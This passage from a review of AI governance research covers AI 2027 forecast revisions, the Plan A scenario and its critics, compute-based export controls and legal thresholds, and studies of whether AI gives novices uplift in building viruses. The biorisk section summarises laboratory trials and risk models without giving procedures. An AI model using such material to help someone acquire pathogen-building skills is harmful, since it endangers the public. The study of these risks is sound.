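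The most important premise is that AI will speed up AI research, so that each improvement brings forward the next. If that is wrong, the events happen years later and governments have time to react. Another important premise is that the leading companies won't slow down on their own. If they do, the race ending no longer follows.

The dates, at least, can be tested. The authors thought the year in the title was the most likely one, but their median estimates were somewhat later. After publication they moved their estimates later, and they have since moved them earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes to the dates but described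 "huge weaknesses" in the method used. The method extrapolated from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and nobody knows how long a task AI must manage before it can replace programmers.

The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that it will beat top experts at almost everything before 2028.

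On this measure, the story did better than the mathematical model its authors built later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of that model. But this is one quantity at one company, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It also provides little evidence about the scenario's politics or endings, which could be wrong even if every date is right.

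### Plan A and the agreement it needs

The AI Futures Project followed its forecast with a plan, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In this scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which then arrives in 2040. The project's launch post says it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The agreement requires AI companies to publish all their research, so that dozens of them catch up with the leaders and nobody can hide a dangerous project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, calls the two countries' joint system of regulation the plan's linchpin. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side keeps its newest computers where the other can reach them, so that a country that breaks the deal loses the computers it would need to benefit from breaking it.

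*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) recommends a policy and presents what happens after its adoption as a prediction. The purpose is to test the policy through what the paper calls scenario scrutiny, in which someone who favours a policy tries to write a detailed, believable story of it working, and usually discovers gaps or unpleasant side effects. Larsen criticises rival proposals as too abstract to examine this way and would like to see competing scenarios for them.

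A detailed story is easier to criticise than an abstract plan, but it is also less likely to come true. If a plan needs five independent steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the whole plan has only a 17% chance. According to Timewell, a Japanese business site, Plan A puts its own chance of happening at 3–15%, and the chance of one of the worse alternatives it describes at 25–50%.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. A commenter on the launch post argued similarly that the scenario depends on American leaders seeing AI and relations with China as one problem by 2028, which few politicians now do. The scenario also leaves out the possibility that the government takes over the AI companies, though this might well be popular.

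This criticism seems right about the first step, since the scenario can't show that the two governments would sign. It is more useful for asking whether an agreement would last. Friedman cites the group's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years, and the scenario depends on it lasting eleven.

Another way to use scenarios is to write several very different ones and look for policies that would help in all of them. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, gives policymakers five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. This approach doesn't require anyone to guess which future is coming, but it favours policies that are acceptable in every scenario over a plan that only makes sense if superintelligence is close.

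### Institutions as the brake

On the day that Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who have a very different view of what matters, announced a new organisation, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does, and that this will set the pace of its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described AI as normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published 12 days after *AI 2027* appeared.

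Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some AI executives expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases within a few years. Sceptics answer that the main obstacle is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but think research should start with that obstacle, for example by studying whether computer simulations could replace part of a trial and which rules a regulator would have to change.

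They plan to measure specific benefits and harms of AI, study job disruption, and work out how to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Most of this is applied research or policy recommendation, so the organisation's macro-strategic view has led to an applied agenda. That view also makes a global halt less attractive, since they want a broad set of defences against AI that is already widely available.

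The two groups disagree partly about evidence. Kapoor and colleagues say AI does far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research alone, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. METR's estimate concerns a company in which people and AI work together. Both findings can be true, because AI could double a laboratory's speed while people still choose the questions. They would conflict only if the laboratory no longer needed the people, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. Even then, the argument about clinical trials would hold unless AI also found a way around the trials.

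The two camps disagree less about policy. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists measures that both can support, including transparency from developers, independent audits and keeping AI from running critical systems by itself.

### What reached governments

There is clearer evidence that officials have encountered these ideas than that they have acted on them. US Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Timewell reports that the AI Futures Project followed Plan A with tentative proposals for American regulation and a one-page summary, and that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The invitation to testify shows that senators were interested, but neither the testimony nor Vance's remark shows that the scenarios led a government to make a decision it would not otherwise have made.

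Similar language is weak evidence too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post about how to "pace" the American frontier, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We must pace the frontier*. He may have taken the word from the project, or both may have picked it up from an existing debate.

Governments' own scenarios aren't evidence of researchers' influence either. *Scenarios for 2040*, published in 2021 by ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, includes a future in which the US and China trade freely while competing for technological dominance. The scenario method, at least, passed from officials to researchers, since the AI Futures Project cites planning by intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic offices as precedents for Plan A.

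The clearest product is a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the detailed design of the Off Switch that MIRI had called for in its agenda six months earlier. Barnett and Scher worked on both documents, so two of the same researchers took the idea from macro-strategy to a recommendation. The treaty doesn't fit the usual definition of policy-recommendation work, because it addresses a coalition of states led by the US and China instead of one jurisdiction. No state has adopted it, and building the political will for it may be harder than drafting it.

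The draft would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and limit the size of training runs, while leaving people free to use today's AI. Much of it is about verification, because the parties wouldn't trust each other. Verification is also central to Plan A and is one of the six capacities in Reuel and colleagues' list of technical problems. Inspectors can't see how cautious a laboratory is, which is what matters in the race model, so Scher and colleagues would have them count the computation used in training and the advanced chips that perform it. The US already controls exports of these chips.

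## Computing power: from strategic lever to export controls and legal thresholds

Inspectors can count chips because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 that this makes computing power, or "compute", a practical lever for governing AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the argument in detail in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and credit Tim Hwang with one of the first versions. The paper's 19 authors came from institutions including GovAI, OpenAI and several universities.

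AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are all files, which people can copy at almost no cost and send anywhere. Chips are different in four ways:

- They are detectable. Training a leading model can take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.
- They are excludable. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, and two people can't both own the same one.
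- They are quantifiable. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how fast they are, can work out how much computation it could do.
- Few firms make them. A handful of companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so a government needs to control only a few points in the chain.

The four properties matter because compute affects what AI can do. Sastry and colleagues cite scaling laws, regularities in how a model's performance improves as developers increase its size, data and training compute. They compare compute to uranium, a physical material that is essential for nuclear weapons and that inspectors can track.

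They think governments could use compute to see what developers are doing, influence who builds what, and enforce rules. For example, a government could keep a register of advanced chips or require several parties to approve a risky training run. The authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and warn that a badly designed one could do more harm than good.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Denying chips to a rival could therefore also allow the leader to be more careful. But the leader would not have to take more care, and the denial may increase the enmity between the two sides.

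### Mapping the supply chain and measuring training runs

The strategic argument depends on facts about the chip industry and training runs, which applied researchers collected. In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) compared countries' strengths at each stage of the industry. Khan says the aim was to show where the US and its allies have the most leverage. A companion brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, recommends how the US can keep that leverage and use it to promote beneficial applications of technologies such as AI.

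Much of the evidence on training runs comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of notable models and their estimated training compute. Sastry and colleagues use its data to show that training compute doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Computation per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, which explains less than a 100-fold increase. Most of the remaining growth came from companies buying many more chips.

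For language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

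6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. If a developer keeps the size of its model secret, outsiders can still estimate the FLOP used, though more roughly, from the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Export controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exporters from selling China the chips most relevant to AI without a licence. It also put strict controls on the machines and software that China would need to make such chips itself. The rule exempted consumer products such as gaming chips, in line with what officials called a "small yard, high fence" approach.

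Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that fell just below the limits. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet them. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then allowed them again three months later.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, the files that contain a trained model's parameters. Companies and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it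 would withdraw the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The administration took another 18 months to formally withdraw it.

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The US was to get 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A BIS rule the next month let officials consider applications case by case. By 11 May 2026 they had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). None of the chips had shipped by then, and in November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite having permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

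Chinese companies could also rent compute. Under the older rules, a company that couldn't buy a chip could still use one over the internet if the chip was in a data centre outside China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology firms. In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset.

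BIS released a rule on remote access less than three weeks later. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. At the efficiency typical of large training runs, that many chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore applies to computing capacity well below what a developer would need to train a leading model in a few months.

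The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and it formally withdraws most of the Diffusion Rule.

Congress may go further. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November that lawmakers were considering three chip measures for the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban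 Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) says that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to go into the bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The administration has been less keen on new limits. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

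### Thresholds in law

Governments have also used compute to decide which models their rules should cover. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order was meant for future models. When Sastry and colleagues published their paper four months later, no publicly known model had reached 10^26, though one appeared to have reached the biological threshold.

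The order also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, but similar thresholds are in force elsewhere.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main effect above the threshold | Status in December 2026 | Does Llama 3.1 405B exceed it? |
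|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Developers report to the government | Revoked January 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | Duties began in August 2025 | Yes |
| US Diffusion Rule, 2025 | 10^26 | Export controls on model weights | Withdrawn before enforcement | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties | In force since January 2026 | No |

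Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is nearly four times the European threshold but 38% of the American ones. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed to train on about 41 trillion tokens. A model that exceeds the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest that presumption.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. In a project for GovAI, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the size of this increase in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started with the total compute used for AI and combined two estimates of its annual growth, one of 3.4-fold and another, based on past training runs, of 6.3-fold. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training publicly released models in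 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest one, Google's Gemini Ultra. Finally, they assumed what share of each year's total the largest model would use, expecting more developers to train models at that scale.

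| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models above the higher threshold grows about 40-fold, and the number above the lower one grows five- or sixfold. Choosing 10^26 would therefore keep a regulator's list of models short for only a few years.

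These forecasts could be higher or lower than the number of models the law will cover. Some of the models may be available only in China, and the EU might not count image and video generators as general-purpose AI. But companies that modify an existing model may have duties of their own, and the database misses many smaller models. The forecasts are most useful for estimating how many staff a regulator will need and for showing that the regulator will have to revisit its threshold.

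### Objections to governing by compute

Training compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes rougher as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to train a model with some dangerous ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need less than 10^25 in a little over two years, putting it below even the European threshold.

A regulator could lower its threshold to keep up, but the threshold would then cover even more ordinary models. Kumar and Manning examine an alternative, a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that a threshold covering all models within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a steady 14–16 new models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a dangerous model could fall below the threshold when someone trains a larger one, even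 though it is no safer than before.

Compute thresholds are best defended as a first filter. Before training begins, there is no model to test, but the developer already knows roughly how much compute it will use. The regulator can use that figure to decide which models need closer attention, then rely on tests of their abilities after training. Sastry and colleagues expected better tests to allow better-targeted rules. A compute filter still misses small, specialised models, which is presumably why the executive order set a much lower threshold for biology.

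Another objection is that a threshold based only on training compute ignores the compute a model uses to answer questions, which developers increasingly raise to improve results. Two models with the same training compute could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Kumar and Manning assumed that most AI compute would go to uses other than training released models, including running models and research experiments.

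Export controls are less exposed to this problem because a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them. The remote-access rule doesn't depend on what a Chinese customer does with the rented chips. If more of AI's progress comes from computation used to run models, the case for controlling chips may get stronger as the case for training thresholds weakens.

Evasion is the most practical objection to export controls. Besides renting chips abroad, Chinese companies can smuggle chips or stockpile equipment before new controls begin. Consumer chips may also become powerful enough to replace the restricted ones. Supporters can reply that controls still make computing more expensive for their targets, and that governments can close loopholes. The Chip Security Act, also proposed for the defence bill, began as a plan to make exporters verify where their chips are, one of the technical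 problems Reuel and colleagues had listed. But closing the rental loophole took four years, during which Megaspeed built a large business on it.

The controls may also hurt the US and its allies. Chip companies depend on trade with China, which has retaliated by restricting exports of raw materials for chipmaking. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China also objected to the measures in the defence bill. Some critics worry that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner, which would eventually leave the US with less leverage. They point to the relatively advanced 7-nanometre chip that a Chinese manufacturer produced for Huawei's phones in 2023. Defenders reply that China was seeking independence in chipmaking long before the October 2022 controls.

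This last dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how fast China's chip industry would have grown without the controls. It also affects when to use controls, because if they speed up Chinese chip production, they are most valuable shortly before a decisive moment in AI development and much less valuable ten years before it. People who expect transformative AI soon therefore have more reason to support strict controls now.

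Like Reuel and colleagues, Sastry and colleagues worry that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing. They also warn that companies' secrets could leak and that licences for large training runs could protect the biggest companies from competition. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and using controls only where acting after the harm would be too late. These safeguards would limit how much information a regulator collects, but they wouldn't solve the problem of concentrated power, since a few companies own the largest computing clusters.

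### How far researchers caused the controls

Officials had their own reasons to care about chips. *Semiconductors* (Platzer and Sargent, 2020), a report for Congress published three months before CSET's supply-chain study, found that many policymakers already saw American strength in chips as vital to national security and the economy. Earlier in 2020 the US had cut Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so officials already knew how to use the supply chain against a foreign company.

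They also worried about America's own dependence. Congress had created a commission on AI and national security in 2018, and American Compass (2022) quotes the commission's finding that the US was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for the most advanced chips. CSET's work addressed both sides of the problem, since mapping the supply chain shows where other countries depend on the US and where the US depends on them.

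Researchers probably had more influence on the design of the controls than on the decision to impose them. CSET had identified points of leverage before the October 2022 rule. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021, and Khan went to work for the National Security Council. These moves gave CSET's ideas a direct route to officials, but they don't show which parts of the rule came from CSET. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) lists CSET's reports among earlier work, which shows that experts on defence policy knew them, but it was published after the controls were imposed.

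There is clearer evidence that research influenced the rules on renting compute. In 2023 several researchers proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, partly to close the loophole left by the export controls. Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a similar requirement covering foreign customers who train very large models. Sastry and colleagues point out this connection. They aren't neutral, since two of them, Heim and Janet Egan, had written one of the proposals, but the timing supports them.

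The November 2026 rule is harder to credit to researchers, although it deals with the same loophole. BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd thing for BIS to say about its own rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, inferred that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House forced it to act. Bessent and other officials had pressed for action on chip exports for months, and the Megaspeed scandal made delay much harder to defend. Researchers had explained the problem three years earlier, but their work hadn't been enough to get it fixed.

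The training thresholds probably owe more to researchers. American officials had defined high-performance computers by their speed since at least the 1990s, but the thresholds are based on the total computation used to train a model, which mainly AI researchers had been estimating. Without their data, a legislator would have had little basis for choosing between 10^25 and 10^26, or for knowing how many models either figure would cover.

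Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to use compute to make AI safer and spread its benefits, but the US has used export controls mainly to stay ahead of China. Export controls don't restrict what American companies do with their own chips, which a safety policy would also have to address. The legal thresholds in the EU and California are closer to the original aim because they apply to developers regardless of which country is ahead.

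Policy also influenced research. Sastry and colleagues cite the October 2022 controls, among other examples, to show that governments can govern compute. Kumar and Manning made their forecast because the EU and the US had already set compute thresholds.

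## AI and biological weapons

Biden's executive order set its compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data than for other models, reflecting a fear that AI could help someone make a pathogen and start an epidemic. The fear grew out of macro-strategic worries about catastrophes, and applied researchers have since tried to measure the risk.

Researchers ask how much AI raises the chance that someone who can't currently make a pathogen will become able to, and call this increase "uplift". They compare it with what the same person could do using a search engine, so a model that only repeats published facts provides very little uplift. Risk depends on more than uplift, because an attacker also has to want to kill large numbers of strangers, get hold of materials, avoid arrest and release something that spreads.

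### Test scores rose faster than experts expected

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known test of AI's practical knowledge in this area. It has 322 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, developed with 57 virologists (AI Frontiers, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

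The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a virology test, among other hypothetical abilities. The median respondent didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but the researchers then ran the comparison and found that AI already did.

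Taken literally, this means that the experts should have multiplied their estimate of the risk by five. But people who expect a high score after 2030 are probably also imagining what else AI might do by then. A high score may be less alarming if it arrives years earlier, without those other capabilities.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In early trials by RAND and OpenAI, people with AI models planned attacks on paper about as well as people with only the internet. But planning is a small part of the work, and the models were much weaker than today's.

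*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a long inventory.

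Of these participants, 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

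The trial's null result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a substantial one because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Outside forecasters also overestimated the novices, predicting that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) made more accurate predictions than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large epidemic.

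Part of the result is probably out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examines the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, including about which pieces of DNA to use. Models from 2026 gave better advice.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the newer models. The AI company Reflection has begun running trials, but the one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) involved no laboratory work. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, citing the small sample and one extreme result. But these make the result uncertain, so they don't support a conclusion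 that the models are safe.

### Why the scores and the trial can both be right

A virology test measures how well a model answers questions written by experts. A novice using the model has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one with their own hands.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports another experiment, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. They still did worse than the models alone. So people lose some of a model's ability when they use it, and seem to lose most of the rest at the laboratory bench. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues said YouTube had helped them more than any other single resource, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading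 instructions.

Tacit knowledge is what people learn only by doing, and experts disagree about how much protection it offers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that it is a weak defence because the easiest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial supports them in one respect, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few participants in either group completed the whole core sequence, even though they all worked in a fully equipped laboratory that somebody else had set up.

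The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* objects that novices are the wrong people to test. Experts can ask better questions and spot mistakes, so AI should make them dangerous sooner. Anthropic's 2026 test of 33 biologists with PhDs gives this some support, since those with AI wrote significantly better plans than those without, though none of the plans was fully workable. However, experts can already do much of the work. The US alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks are extremely rare because most people who could carry one out don't want to.

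### From test results to expected deaths

Any estimate of the risk therefore has to include how many people would try. Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors of the laboratory trial, made such an estimate for GovAI. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. States and larger terrorist organisations would need a separate analysis. His model multiplies six quantities:

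expected deaths per year = people × share with the skill × share not stopped × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

He does this separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. He then asks what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds: enabling another 10% of science graduates in a trial to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helping people write attack plans that experts judge "satisfactory".

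| Quantity | Without this AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with the skill (of about 150,000) | 20% | 40% |
| Science graduates with the skill (of about 20 million) | 1% | 11% |
| Others with the skill (of about 200 million) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Capable biology PhDs who try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Capable science graduates who try each year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
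| Capable others who try each year | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | about 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The extra 12,000 deaths a year come from an increase of about 0.85 percentage points in the annual probability of an epidemic, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The model's input is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic (range 100,000 to 10 million), which would imply about 21,000 extra deaths a year. The figures probably differ because Righetti's headline numbers are medians from simulations, and multiplying the medians of such skewed quantities need not give the median of their product. His 90% range for the scenario with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, so the average must be well above 14,000.

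Science graduates account for most of the increase. Without the AI, about half of the attempts by people with the skill come from biology PhDs. With it, more than two-thirds come from science graduates, because 11 times as many of them have the skill and each is twice as likely to try. If AI increased skill but not willingness to try, the number of attempts would be a little over half as large. Willingness is also the hardest input to check, because no survey could show whether three in 100 million or three in ten million graduates would try to cause an epidemic. A tenfold error in this figure would change the result about tenfold.

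The laboratory trial found no effect close to Righetti's 10-point threshold. But the top of its confidence interval for the core tasks corresponds to a rise of about 11 points, so the trial doesn't quite rule out an effect of that size. The trial was also easier than a real attempt, since the laboratory was ready to use and the tasks were simplified.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own inputs. Their median annual probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The forecasters who had studied the laboratory trial saw a weaker connection between skill and risk. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of an outbreak would only double.

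### What AI companies do with the results

The model was meant to help AI companies decide when to strengthen their safeguards. Their safety frameworks typically call for this once an AI model reaches some level of biological ability, but test scores don't show how much harm that level would cause. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 extra deaths come to about $50 billion, which would not meet it. The gap between the two estimates is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either one, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for determining whether an AI model has reached that threshold.

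Companies also use different thresholds. Harvard's Belfer Center describes their frameworks as useful but not standardised, and vulnerable to competitive pressure. Reflection tested whether Beam would help an attacker more than a rival model does, which is a reasonable way to judge the effect of releasing it. But if every company compares its model with a competitor's latest, the help available to attackers could grow a lot while each release seems to add little.

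Outsiders can check these judgements only if companies describe their tests properly. In 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for this purpose that initially covers chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. The standard can make weak evidence easier to spot, but it is voluntary and doesn't set a limit on what a model may be able to do.

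The connection between scores and laboratory skill remains uncertain. In October 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million for a study of the question, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders is worthwhile however much AI actually helps people build biological weapons. Many companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. If they check the sequence against known dangers and verify the customer's identity, they can stop an attacker from turning information into physical material, whether that information came from an AI or a textbook.

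This recommendation is much older than the AI models that now make it seem urgent. Scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus chemically, and companies began developing screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). A federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government focus on the point when customers order DNA, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

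Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. They explain the increase with the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. AI was part of the recognised problem, along with the coronavirus pandemic and earlier experiments in which scientists rebuilt pathogens. Intelligence about foreign weapons programmes helped make the politics favourable. Some people had wanted screening for years, and research on AI gave them a new argument for it.

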